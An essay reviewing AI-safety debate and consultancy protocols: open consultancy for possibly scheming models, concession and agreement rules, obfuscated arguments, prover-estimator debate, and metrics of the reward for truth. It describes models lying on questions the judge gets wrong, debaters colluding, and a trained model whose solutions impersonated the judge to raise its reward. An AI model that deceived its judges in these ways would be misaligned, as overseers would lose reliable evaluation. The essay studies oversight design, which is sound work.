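The researcher who defended the 50/50 rule in reply to Roger acknowledged that consultancy might close much of its gap with debate during training. The two methods might also make different kinds of mistakes, and testing them on pairs of answers chosen in advance would not reveal the difference.

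For actual training, the same researcher wanted the model to choose the answer it expected the judge to find most convincing, then debate it against the answer it thought next most likely to win. This would remove the random assignment, but a debater would still have to defend the second answer.

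## The case for letting one model choose

In his March 2024 post *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger proposed letting one model choose a side and argue for it without an opponent, which is simpler than a debate between the two most convincing answers. The post is about models that may be scheming, meaning that they appear to cooperate while pursuing other goals. Roger argues that letting even such a model choose its side can work if training rewards it only for being convincing.

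### Training a model to pick the convincing side

Roger assumes a question with two possible answers, a trusted non-expert judge, and an untrusted expert model. Training works as in regular consultancy, except that the model chooses which side to argue for instead of having it assigned by a coin flip. The model's reward is the probability the judge gives to that side after reading the justification.

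After training, regular consultancy still needs the coin and the judge, whereas an open consultant's choice is itself the final answer.

Suppose a judge reads the model's best case for an answer and then gives a probability that the answer is correct. Call this probability c_c for the correct answer and c_i for the incorrect one. A model that knows both numbers and wants reward will choose the correct answer if and only if c_c > c_i. A schemer that prefers to give the wrong answer loses reward each time it does, so training makes this behaviour rarer.

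Some made-up numbers show how this compares with regular consultancy, for a judge who accepts any answer it considers more than 50% likely.

| c_c | c_i | Regular consultancy is right | Open consultancy is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | always | always |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | half the time | always |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | half the time | never |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | never | never |

If a judge scores the argument for the truth at 0.9 and the argument for the falsehood at 0.8, it believes whichever one it reads, so its verdict in regular consultancy depends on the coin toss that assigns the model a side. In open consultancy, the model chooses the side with the higher score, so the judge reaches the right verdict as long as the truth scores higher. If the scores are reversed, the judge does better with the coin toss, because a model that can choose will always argue for the falsehood.

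If the scores are equal, a scheming model can give the wrong answer every time without lowering its score. Roger replies that if someone knew the judge couldn't tell the sides apart on a question, they should answer it at random instead of consulting an AI. That is true, but it requires knowing which questions those are.

### Judges who are nearly useless

Roger thinks open consultancy can even beat debate when the judge is very noisy. In his first toy model, each answer's convincingness follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The mean is ε for the correct answer and −ε for the incorrect one, where ε is much smaller than σ.

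Take ε = 0.1 and σ = 1. A debate in this model compares one draw from each distribution. The difference between them has mean 0.2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41, so the debate picks the correct answer with probability

P(c_c > c_i) = Φ(0.2 / 1.41) ≈ 0.56,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An open consultant can't tell in advance how the noise will fall. It expects 0.1 for arguing the truth and −0.1 for arguing a falsehood, so it always argues the truth and is always right. Training averages out the noise that spoils each single debate. After about 200 justifications for each kind of answer, the difference of 0.2 is already twice its standard error.

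Open consultancy's advantage over debate depends on the model being unable to predict the noise, which Roger lists among his "somewhat unrealistic" assumptions. A consultant that could predict it perfectly would choose the wrong answer on the 44% of questions where that answer scores higher, and open consultancy would be right 56% of the time, just like debate. A model would probably learn to predict some of the noise as it trains against the same judge.

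His second toy model makes the same point with a judge who reads only Spanish. Suppose 2% of the texts are in Spanish. A Spanish quotation for the correct side makes the judge certain, and any other quotation leaves the judge at 50%. Debate gets the Spanish texts and half of the others right, or 51% in all. A consultant that doesn't know the judge reads only Spanish earns 0.51 on average by arguing for the truth and at most 0.50 by arguing for a falsehood, so it should always tell the truth. A consultant that did know could lie about the other 98% of texts without earning less.

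Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both regular consultancy and debate on the story questions Khan and colleagues had used, provided that training uses no trick that helps the model fit the judge's verdicts. He gave 50% for a similar win on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, if the model reasons before it commits to an answer.

Roger's evidence came from Khan and colleagues, whose lone consultants convinced the judge much more often when they had the correct answer. Selecting for persuasive arguments narrowed that gap, which looks bad for open consultancy. Roger expected the gap to grow in log odds, which he considers the natural scale for the reward, but he didn't test this. For example, if the judge's acceptance of correct answers rose from 80% to 98% and of incorrect answers from 60% to 90%, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 8, while the difference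 in log odds would grow from about 1.0 to 1.7. So the incentive to be honest could get weaker or stronger as the model improves, depending on the scale.

### Reasoning before committing

Suppose the question is whether a complicated mathematical statement is true, and only a long computation can settle it. A model that has to argue for "true" shouldn't start the computation in front of the judge, because half the time the result will contradict its side. It does better to start from its assigned answer and construct a justification. A model that can choose its side can do the computation first and then argue for whatever comes out.

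Roger calls this version "CoT-before" open consultancy, after chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He adds that the judge could encourage it, since a model that starts reasoning without an obvious conclusion in mind may be showing good faith. The benefit should be largest when the model can't reason privately. The debaters in Kenton and colleagues' (2024) experiments were able to, so they could have worked out the answer first and shown the judge only the argument for their assigned side. A model that does this loses little by being assigned a side, but the judge never sees its honest reasoning.

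The researcher who defended the 50/50 rule replied that debaters could also reason first. One could sample many chains of thought, see which answers they lead to, and let the reward for winning influence the choice. Roger agreed that this is often a good way to argue for the correct answer, but thought it might be terrible for the incorrect one, because a model would have to keep sampling until a mistake in its reasoning led it to that answer.

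He suggested giving the judge of an ordinary debate the open consultant's reasoning as extra evidence. A person or weaker model would still make the final decision and could see the reasons for it, but the judge's noise would again affect the result. He also suggested "distilled debate", in which an expert predicts who would win a debate and its prediction becomes the answer. The prediction would smooth out the judge's noise and still take account of what an opponent would have said. But this method would lose the advantage of reasoning first, and a person would find it harder to see why an answer had won.

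### A judge who learns to trust

If the designer trains the judge together with an open consultant that is usually right, the judge may learn to trust the consultant's every choice completely. Roger warns that the consultant would then get the maximum reward every time, and training could no longer change its behavior.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this situation for a grader that sometimes makes mistakes when marking answers right or wrong. Let J be the share of right answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Under the paper's training method, which compares several answers to the same question, the model moves towards right answers if J is positive and towards wrong ones if J is negative. A judge who believes everything accepts every answer, right or wrong, so J = 0 and the model learns nothing.

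The same judge could score very well on a test of accuracy, which was one reason for the 50/50 rule. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) call this arrangement OpenTrust in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time.

Roger's remedy is for the judge to score each justification as if the side had been assigned at random. He would train an expert by regular consultancy on similar questions with known answers, and train the judge alongside it to recognise when the expert is defending a falsehood. So even for open consultancy, training the judge may require assigning some sides and rewarding an expert for making falsehoods convincing.

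### Khan's objection

Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 experiments with persuasive debaters, doubted that anyone could assume c_c > c_i for a lone consultant. He said he could write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and that a non-expert who saw only one of them might accept it, whichever it was. In a debate the judge sees both arguments and can accept only one, so the judge's probabilities for the two sides, d_c and d_i, sum to 1. No such constraint applies to c_c and c_i, because they come from separate conversations.

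Khan therefore rejected the idea that an argument is equally convincing in every protocol. Roger's first toy model assumes that putting the two justifications side by side changes neither score, but Khan thought the comparison was the entire point of debate. He also thought regular consultancy was clearly better when the falsehood is more convincing, since a scheming model would take every opportunity to mislead.

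Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very smart AIs, particularly ones that gain little from reasoning first, because arguments often need to respond to each other. He also said he might have overstated open consultancy's advantage over regular consultancy. But he considered it an empirical question when and for which tasks this interaction between arguments starts to matter, and he still thought one should be able to identify the questions on which the judge has no signal.

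I think Khan is right that evidence about debate can't establish Roger's condition, since honest debaters may win because the judge heard them answer the other side. But Khan's argument doesn't show that the condition fails either, and two probabilities can add up to 1 without the truth getting the larger one.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured something close to the quantity in dispute. They run a protocol once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for a false one, then subtract the second score from the first:

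ASD = log p_true − log p_false.

ASD stands for agent score difference, and each p is the judge's probability for the answer the model defended. If the judge gives the truthful model 0.8 and the lying one 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. Their experiment used a related score, which has a maximum of 2 and is 0 when the truth has no advantage. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, the questions were 100 school mathematics problems, and some of the arguing models had a calculator.

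| What the judge gets before deciding | Advantage of the truth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| A consultant it can question | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

The truth had an advantage in every row, so Roger's condition held on average. But having the judge hear a single argument gave the model no more reason to be honest than rewarding it for agreeing with what the judge already believed. When the judge could ask the consultant questions, most of the advantage disappeared, apparently because the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. The falsehood could also score higher on some questions despite the average, and an open consultant would learn to lie on those. These models only argued the side they were assigned.

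In a later comment on Kenton and colleagues' (2024) experiments, Roger said he most wanted to see someone train a consultant to be as convincing as possible while letting it choose its side. This would test whether the consultant eventually argues for answers it thinks are wrong or only for those it thinks are true.

Kenton and colleagues (2026) came close to this experiment when they trained their mathematics model without a critic. Its accuracy rose to about 73% and then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Even if the truth is easier to argue for at the start, training can find arguments that make wrong answers easier to argue for. With an opposing critic, accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed near its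 peak, although the critic needed a word limit to stop it from winning just by writing more. Kenton and colleagues measured whether the answers were right, not whether the model believed them, but the result still supports Khan much more than Roger.

Someone who wants to keep a single adviser could make its persuasiveness matter less. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses one model because a user typically reviews only one model's answer. Whether its protocol accepts an answer depends only on whether the answer passes a set of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through.

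### Giving the chooser an opponent

Open debate still lets the protagonist choose which answer to defend, and it adds the comparison Khan wanted because the antagonist has to defend the other answer. Roger admitted he hadn't really considered debate as a reward signal, and agreed that it would share the benefits of open consultancy if the verdict were also used to train the choice of answer.

The opponent also helps judges catch the model's own mistakes. In his comment on Kenton and colleagues (2024), Roger described open consultancy as a way of extracting what a model believes, which can't catch such mistakes. If a lone consultant believes something false, nobody argues against it, whereas in open debate the antagonist has to, even if it is a copy with the same false belief. Judges in Kenton and colleagues' study caught wrong choices more often in open debate than in open consultancy.

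The drawback is that the antagonist must defend a false answer whenever the protagonist is right. Kenton and colleagues (2024) report that, on text-only questions where the judge and debaters had the same information, the model chose the correct answer 84% of the time. Over 100 such questions, the protagonist would defend 84 true answers and 16 false ones, and believe all of them. If the antagonist were a copy of the protagonist, it would defend the opposite answers, 84 of them false, and believe none of them. If sides were assigned at random, each debater would defend 50 false answers on average.

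So open debate spares the protagonist from arguing for something it rejects, but there is just as much insincere argument as before, all of it now made by the antagonist. As the protagonist gets better, the antagonist more often has to attack true answers. In self-play the same model plays both roles, so Elasky and Nakasako's objection to training models on wrong positions applies as much as it did under assigned sides.

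A designer might try to avoid this by training only the protagonist and using another model as a fixed opponent. Kenton and colleagues (2026) tried fixed critics in preliminary experiments and found them no better than having no critic. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the model it criticises.

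## The case for letting a debater concede, agree or decline

A critic that has to oppose every answer, like the antagonist in open debate, will also oppose the right ones. Several researchers have proposed rules that let a debater admit that an objection is good, agree with its opponent, say that nobody knows, or give a probability instead of taking a side. Every such rule needs a payoff, and a model in training will learn from that payoff even if it rewards something the designer didn't intend.

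### Ceding one objection at a time

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and two colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people about tricky physics questions. The dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the conversation away from their weak points. So the team replaced free conversation with strict rules, which they published in *Writeup*.

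In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims, then raise objections to each other's arguments. A debater can cede or challenge each objection they receive. If they cede it, it becomes part of their argument. If they challenge it, it may become the topic of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate. The judge decides once no challenged objections remain or the debate has reached its maximum depth.

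Suppose Bob claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. He says that five of them are below 10, and Alice objects that there are only four. If Bob challenges her, the next round is about the primes below 10, and he will soon have to defend a fifth one that doesn't exist. If he cedes, he needs five primes between 10 and 20 to keep his total of nine, and there are only four. An honest debater who had made a slip could correct it and still win, because ceding an objection carries no penalty in itself.

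The difficulty is how the judge should interpret a concession. The team told judges to assume that a ceded objection would, more likely than not, have succeeded if debated. They were fairly sure this was wrong. Suppose the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning. He gains by raising any objection with a better chance of success than that, say 12%. The honest debater would win a round about this objection 88% of the time, but if ceding it leaves her with a 90% chance of winning the debate, she cedes. The judge then mistakes a bad objection for a good one. If this makes the judge trust her less, ceding no longer leaves her with a 90% chance, and perhaps she should have challenged the objection. How the judge should interpret a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on how they expect the judge to interpret it. The team left this unresolved.

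They also told judges that one debater was completely honest, so anything both debaters agreed on must be true. One debater was honest in their experiments, but in self-play both may be dishonest, and they could then establish a falsehood just by agreeing on it. The team replied that as long as honesty beats lying, what happens when both debaters lie doesn't change the best strategy. But they worried that during training, a model might start out somewhat dishonest and get no reward for becoming slightly more honest.

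A debater who made a false claim early on also has a reason to defend it later. Irving and colleagues considered removing this incentive by using a new pair of agents for each turn and having the judge score every pair separately. An agent would then gain nothing by defending a mistake made by an earlier agent on its side, so it could admit the mistake. However, scoring single statements may be much harder than scoring a whole debate, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

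### What a concession should pay

Conceding the whole debate is a bigger step, and the designer has to decide how to score it. In this illustration, which doesn't come from any published protocol, a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. A debater that concedes scores c, and its opponent scores 1 − c. A debater that thinks it has a chance p of winning expects to score p on average by arguing, so it concedes when p < c.

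At c = 0 a debater never gains by conceding, even when its case is hopeless. The table compares this with c = 0.35.

| Side the debater has to defend | Chance of winning | Best choice at c = 0 | Best choice at c = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, and the judge will easily see why | 5% | Argue | Concede |
| False, but fairly plausible | 30% | Argue | Concede |
| False, but very plausible | 60% | Argue | Argue |
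| True, but the judge is unlikely to believe it | 20% | Argue | Concede |
| True, and easy to defend | 90% | Argue | Argue |

At c = 0.35 the debater gives up two of the false sides, as the designer hoped. But it also gives up a true side that the judge would probably reject, and keeps defending a false one that the judge finds convincing. Under this rule, the debater decides based on whether it thinks it can win, regardless of whether it believes its answer.

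Raising c doesn't fix this. At c = 0.5, if the debaters agree about their chances, the weaker one always concedes, and the judge hears a debate only when the chances are exactly even. A fixed reward for conceding also distorts the winner's reward. At c = 0.35, any answer that would win more than 65% of the time earns exactly 0.65 because the opponent concedes, so an overwhelmingly good answer earns no more than a decent one.

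The designer could bring the truth back in by auditing some concessions against known answers. Suppose that the designer knows the answer to one question in ten, that the debater can't tell which questions these are, and that conceding on them earns an extra 2 points if the conceded side was false and costs 2 points if it was true. If the debater gives its own side a probability π of being true, conceding is worth on average

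0.35 + 0.2(1 − 2π).

The debater now concedes when its chance of winning is below this threshold. For a side that it is 95% sure is true, the threshold falls to 0.17, so it would argue for the unpopular truth in the table, which has a 20% chance of winning. For a side that it is 95% sure is false, the threshold rises to 0.53. The debater's belief therefore affects its decision, though 0.53 is still too low to make it give up the very plausible falsehood.

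An audit on questions with known answers would show how often debaters concede true sides and how often they concede false ones, even if the result doesn't affect their reward. But such questions tend to be easier than the ones that need a debate. A model that can tell them apart could concede honestly on the easy questions and argue to win on the others.

A graded verdict might have some of the same effect without a separate penalty. Irving and colleagues point out that a Go player who is behind has reason to start a large, risky fight, because losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. A losing debater might gamble on a lie for the same reason. If the judge could give Alice any score between −1 and 1 and Bob the negative of it, a reckless lie would lower the liar's score on average. A debater who was behind might then do better to admit a weak point and defend the rest. But the judge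 would have to make a finer judgement than who won, and Irving and colleagues weren't sure how to ask people for one.

### Making it cheaper to give up than to bluff

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay posted online, contains the closest thing to a published scoring rule for conceding. Two models take turns, and after each turn the judge scores only the new statement. If it seems to defeat the previous argument, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A speaker who concedes, or says something unconvincing, gets 0.

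In the essay's example, someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. The first model suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for the office. The judge agrees with the second model, which gains 1 point while the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that everyone at the office is too health-conscious for donuts. This time the judge agrees with the first model, and the second concedes.

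The penalty has to be larger than the gain because of what happens when a debater runs out of honest replies. Suppose it could still make a dishonest one that the judge would accept at first. This earns 1 point immediately, but an honest opponent will refute it unless the debate ends first, which happens with probability p. If a defeat cost only 1 point, the dishonest reply would be worth

1 − (1 − p) = p

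on average, so lying would always be slightly better than conceding. With a penalty of 2 it is worth 1 − 2(1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is negative as long as the debate is more likely to continue than to end.

The same penalty can silence an honest debater. Rohin, a reader, pointed out in the comments that the first model could open with a lie, and the second might concede despite knowing a good objection, because it expected the first to answer with another lie. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2, an objection that the judge accepts is worth making only if the chance of a successful reply is below 50%. The essay's author called this problem "really bad" and eventually admitted that the essay gave little argument for abandoning zero-sum scores.

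The scoring in the kitten example has another problem. Both models end on −1, but they would both have ended on 0 if the second had conceded immediately. Each successful objection lowers their combined score by a point, so two models that care about that score should never object. Two perfectly honest models with nothing to object to would also concede immediately, so the designer can't tell from an early concession whether the models are honest or protecting their combined score.

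The essay identifies one real advantage of letting the losing debater concede. If researchers could detect lying from a model's internal workings, they could penalise lies during training, but not in a debate whose rules require one side to lie. If the debater with the worse case can concede, the penalty no longer conflicts with the rules. The debaters in the 2018 proposal could also avoid this conflict by choosing the same answer.

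In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano penalized continuing a debate instead of rewarding concession. Debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to examine next, and the debate ended if neither was willing to do so. This was meant to stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever.

None of the works discussed here reports an experiment in which debaters were rewarded for conceding, so the case for such rewards rests only on arguments like those above.

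### When agreement pays both debaters

A critic that finds nothing wrong with a solution hasn't lost an argument, so it may seem odd to make it concede. The proposer-critic debates run by Elasky and colleagues let it agree instead. Since both participants can win or lose, the possible outcomes are presumably these:

| Critic's position | Judge accepts the solution | Judge rejects the solution |
|---|---|---|
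| Agrees | Both win | Both lose |
| Disagrees | Only the proposer wins | Only the critic wins |

The shared verdicts that Elasky and Nakasako used make sense when two participants each write a program, because both programs can pass every test or both can fail.

Letting the critic agree removes the pressure to invent flaws, because it can win by confirming a good solution. But it also weakens the incentive to report real ones. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of solutions when the critic agrees, and rejects 70% when the critic reports a genuine mistake. A critic that has found a mistake then wins more often by agreeing. If it won only when the judge rejected the solution, it would have a 20% chance of winning by agreeing and a 70% chance by reporting the mistake, so it would report the mistake, but it would also attack every correct solution.

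Irving and colleagues rejected a similar idea in 2018. Because training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, they considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest. But nobody can give the judge a definition of honesty in advance, so the debaters could make statements that are consistent with each other but both false. Debate relies on each debater having a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a shared reward gives them a reason not to.

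Vojtěch Kovařík made the same point with numbers, in a passage that *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but say nothing if both debaters lose when the judge is confused.

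Debaters can collude in this way without a secret agreement. In self-play, both roles would earn a reward for agreeing, so training would reinforce agreement twice. Keeping the total reward fixed avoids this. If the debater that concedes gets c and its opponent gets 1 − c, the two always share 1 point and can't increase that total by agreeing.

Elasky and colleagues didn't train their critics, so nothing in their experiments pushed the critics towards easy agreement. They compared each critic's recorded position with the correct answer, which amounts to the kind of audit described above. Such a comparison would reveal a critic that had learned to agree with everything, at least on problems where a test can show who was right.

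### Refusing an assigned side

Before the debate starts, a debater could decline the side the experimenter assigned. None of the works discussed here sets or tests a payoff for declining, so a designer would have to choose one without evidence.

If refusing counts as a loss, it has the same problem as conceding at c = 0, and training will gradually remove any tendency to refuse. If refusing earns a fixed reward, the debater refuses whenever its chance of winning is lower than that reward, so it refuses true sides that are hard to defend as well as false ones. Replacing the debater that refuses keeps the debate going, but then someone else has to argue for the falsehood.

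The designer also has to decide whether to tell the judge that a debater has refused its side. Suppose a model refuses 80% of false sides and 10% of true ones. If the experimenter assigns true and false sides equally often, about 89% of the model's refusals are of false sides. A judge who knew this could often skip the debate and rule against the refused side. But if a model trying to make a falsehood win were assigned the true side, it could then succeed by refusing, and would lose only the reward it might have earned by arguing.

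### Claiming that nobody knows

A debater who concedes is saying that the other side is right. But sometimes neither side can establish its answer, because the debaters don't know or because settling the question would take too long. For such cases, Irving and colleagues proposed a rule that rewards a justified claim of ignorance as much as any other win.

In the vacation example, Alice could claim that Bali and Alaska are too different for anyone to compare with confidence. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that the judge didn't think was offset by a very different advantage of Alaska.

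Irving and colleagues make this more precise with a game in which the debaters can show the judge only 100 moves. Alice claims that the game will take too long to settle within that limit. She then plays to delay the end, while Bob tries to win quickly. If he wins within 100 moves, he has proved her wrong. Otherwise, she has shown that the result depends on moves the debate can't reach. Alice has to force a long game against an opponent who is trying to end it, so she can't prove her claim just by pointing out that long games exist. Professional Go games, for example, rarely last more than 400 moves, but researchers have constructed a Go game that lasts more than 10⁴⁷.

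The rule fails if the judge is too receptive to doubt, because the best strategy is then to argue that nobody can be certain of anything. The designer would at least notice this, since most debates would end with a claim of ignorance. The opposite failure is harder to notice. If Alice confidently answers a question that she should have called unanswerable, and Bob can't persuade the judge of that, the result looks to the designer like an ordinary win for Alice. Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance acceptable but think successful lies could be disastrous.

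### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

A debater may also know the answer but be unable to say what is wrong with the other side's argument. This happened to Barnes when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirted further. She was pretty sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake when arguing the honest side. Under the rules in *Writeup*, an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it, so the honest side lost the point without conceding it.

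Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could produce such an argument for every physics question they were studying, without knowing where the flaw was. The debater chooses a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and would have about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer were wrong. The debater then argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, and repeats the procedure to defend that claim. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

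The usual method of narrowing the dispute doesn't help if the honest debater has to guess which part to examine. Suppose a long argument contains eight mistakes, and each round lets her continue with one half of it. If she can't tell which half is worse, she leaves behind about half of the remaining mistakes each time. After three rounds about one is left, and after a few more probably none, in which case the debate ends on a true claim and the dishonest debater wins.

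Barnes and Christiano also give an example about an enormous number, RSA-2048. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime with a test that works without finding any factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would succeed, because the judge could learn that the test is easy to check and factors are hard to find. The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments.

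Reversing the rule, so that the judge rejects any argument the opponent confidently calls flawed, would let a liar defeat a long and correct argument without finding anything wrong with it. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who insists that there is a mistake somewhere, and a series of checks that find nothing wrong. But if the judge treats silence as a concession, hidden mistakes get through.

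### Giving a probability instead of a side

A debater who can't locate a mistake can still say how likely each step is to be wrong, but this requires a different way of scoring. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the closer forecast wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters by how much evidence the outcome gives for one forecast over the other. One can measure this as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to the outcome. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains 0.02 when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false. That is an average loss of about 0.09, so the honest debater scores better on average.

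This makes it safe to state a doubt honestly, but it leaves open who should win a debate when nobody can find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) address that in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of supporting or opposing it. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's number is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. Bob wins if neither of them can locate a flaw.

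Alice now has to point to a specific mistake in Bob's probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with not much more computation than Alice uses, Bob can always find probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth. They construct Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, so her strategy has to be fixed before his. If her argument is false, she can't on average find a probability that is noticeably wrong, however well she has hidden the flaw.

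They compare this to reviewing code. Spotting a bug by reading is difficult, but a reviewer can often guess where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. If Alice has written a program that fails in a way neither she nor Bob can identify, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she will have no reliable way to show that he is being unreasonable.

Bob can abuse this by being slightly too doubtful about everything. Suppose a correct argument has 100 independent steps and fails if any of them fails. If Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 37% chance, compared with 90% if he gave each step 99.9%. Alice would have to win the debate over a difference of less than one percentage point per step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes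 in the probabilities of its parts. A program with many overlapping tests might qualify, because no single test has to be decisive.

Some true answers may have no stable argument that the prover can find, and the protocol then rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the guarantee against false arguments doesn't depend on stability, so these rejections make the protocol less useful but not less safe. This seems a reasonable trade-off, although it is hard to know how many important questions it leaves unanswered. Stability has also been difficult to define. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects by limiting changes in each claim's overall probability instead of its probability given other claims.

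In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play this game. The prover and the estimator were two copies of a small language model with about a billion parameters, and they played on multiple-choice questions about long texts. Stronger models judged the final claims. The estimator learned from those judgements how accurate its probabilities had been, and Guan and Hou updated the prover with reinforcement learning every fifth round.

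The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour and mostly earned negative rewards. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although training the larger one for 120 rounds took four days. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

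Guan and Hou conclude that a rule with good incentives in theory may not give a model anything it can learn from. They also conclude that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They list small models, shallow debates and unreliable rewards as limitations, and they never tested whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments. The estimator also failed to improve even though it learned directly from labelled claims, with no opponent's payoff involved, which bad incentives can't easily explain. More likely, these models were too weak, or the labels too noisy, for the experiment to test the incentives at all.

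## Does the reward favour the side the debater believes?

Guan and Hou's models learned too little to show what the game had rewarded. One can predict what a better learner would do by comparing how often it wins when it argues for what it believes with how often it wins when it argues for something else. As in the example of the debater deciding whether to concede, its beliefs matter only if they help it estimate its chance of winning.

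### What free choice and assigned sides reward

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Two copies of a model debate questions that have one true and one false answer, and both copies know which is true. If they give the same answer, each wins half the time. If their answers differ, a good judge picks the true one 70% of the time and a poor judge 45% of the time.

| Judge | Debater's answer | Wins against a truthful opponent | Wins against a lying opponent |
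|---|---|---|---|
| Good (70%) | True | 50% | 70% |
| Good (70%) | False | 30% | 50% |
| Poor (45%) | True | 50% | 45% |
| Poor (45%) | False | 55% | 50% |

Whatever its opponent does, a debater that is free to choose gains 20 percentage points by telling the truth with the good judge and 5 points by lying with the poor judge. With the poor judge, both copies therefore end up giving the false answer.

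Now suppose the experimenter assigns the sides and the good judge decides. Over 1,000 debates, the model wins 350 of the 500 in which it defends a true answer and 150 of the 500 in which it defends a false one. It wins more often when it defends the truth, but training can only reinforce what it said in the debates it won, including the 150 it won with a false answer.

Assigning sides has an advantage when the judge is poor. Letting the model choose its side would then train it to give false answers, whereas assigning sides only makes it better at arguing for both.

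Real judges are good on some questions and poor on others. Suppose the judge picks the truth 70% of the time on 80 questions out of 100 and 45% of the time on the other 20, an average of 65%. A debater that can't tell the two kinds apart does best by always telling the truth, but one that can does best by lying on the 20. So a model may become less honest during training as it learns which questions the judge tends to get wrong, even if the judge hasn't changed.

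Debaters can also be mistaken. If a model's beliefs are right 80% of the time and the good judge decides, the side it believes is correct wins 62% of the time (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%). The reward still favours the model's own opinion, but less than it favours the truth.

### Scoring a protocol by its reward for truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure this incentive directly with the agent score difference, which is the reward for arguing the truth minus the reward for arguing a falsehood. In a debate between identical models that speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the model takes, so the metric gives the same information as the judge's accuracy. In a consultancy the two can differ, because a protocol can have an accurate judge but a weak incentive, or the reverse.

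The published scores come from a squared-error rule. For a debate, the score is twice the difference between the probabilities that the judge gives to the true and the false answer. The best debate score, 1.42, means that the judge gave the true answer a probability of about 86% on average. A judge that heard no arguments scored 1.24, or about 81%. Most of the incentive to tell the truth came from what the judge could already work out about school mathematics, and the debate added roughly five percentage points.

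Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also estimate how a model would behave if it could choose. They assume that it argues for the truth with probability

q = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)),

where ASD is the agent score difference and β is a number that says how weakly the model responds to the reward. At β = 1, the value they use, the model would argue for the truth about 81% of the time in their best debate format. In a consultancy where the judge asks questions, it would do so only 57% to 59% of the time. As β approaches zero, the model always takes the side with the higher score, however small the difference.

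Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work look at the worst scores as well as the average, because a very capable model might need only one successful deception, such as a piece of insecure code, to do serious damage.

The metric also relies on models that lie when prompted. If they lie badly, the truth will seem to have a larger advantage than it would against a model trained to lie.

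### Models that couldn't defend a wrong answer

Researchers at New York University ran into this problem in 2024. They asked people who couldn't program to judge which of two outputs a short piece of code would produce, with help from a debate or a consultancy. Five judges took part in two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. GPT-4 Turbo argued about easy problems in the first pilot, and Claude 3 Opus argued about harder ones in the second.

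The researchers then dropped that version of the project. On easy problems they couldn't get the models to argue competently for wrong answers, and on harder ones the models made too many mistakes whichever answer they defended. The judges did so well with a single consultant that the experiment no longer resembled a person facing an expert who could deceive them.

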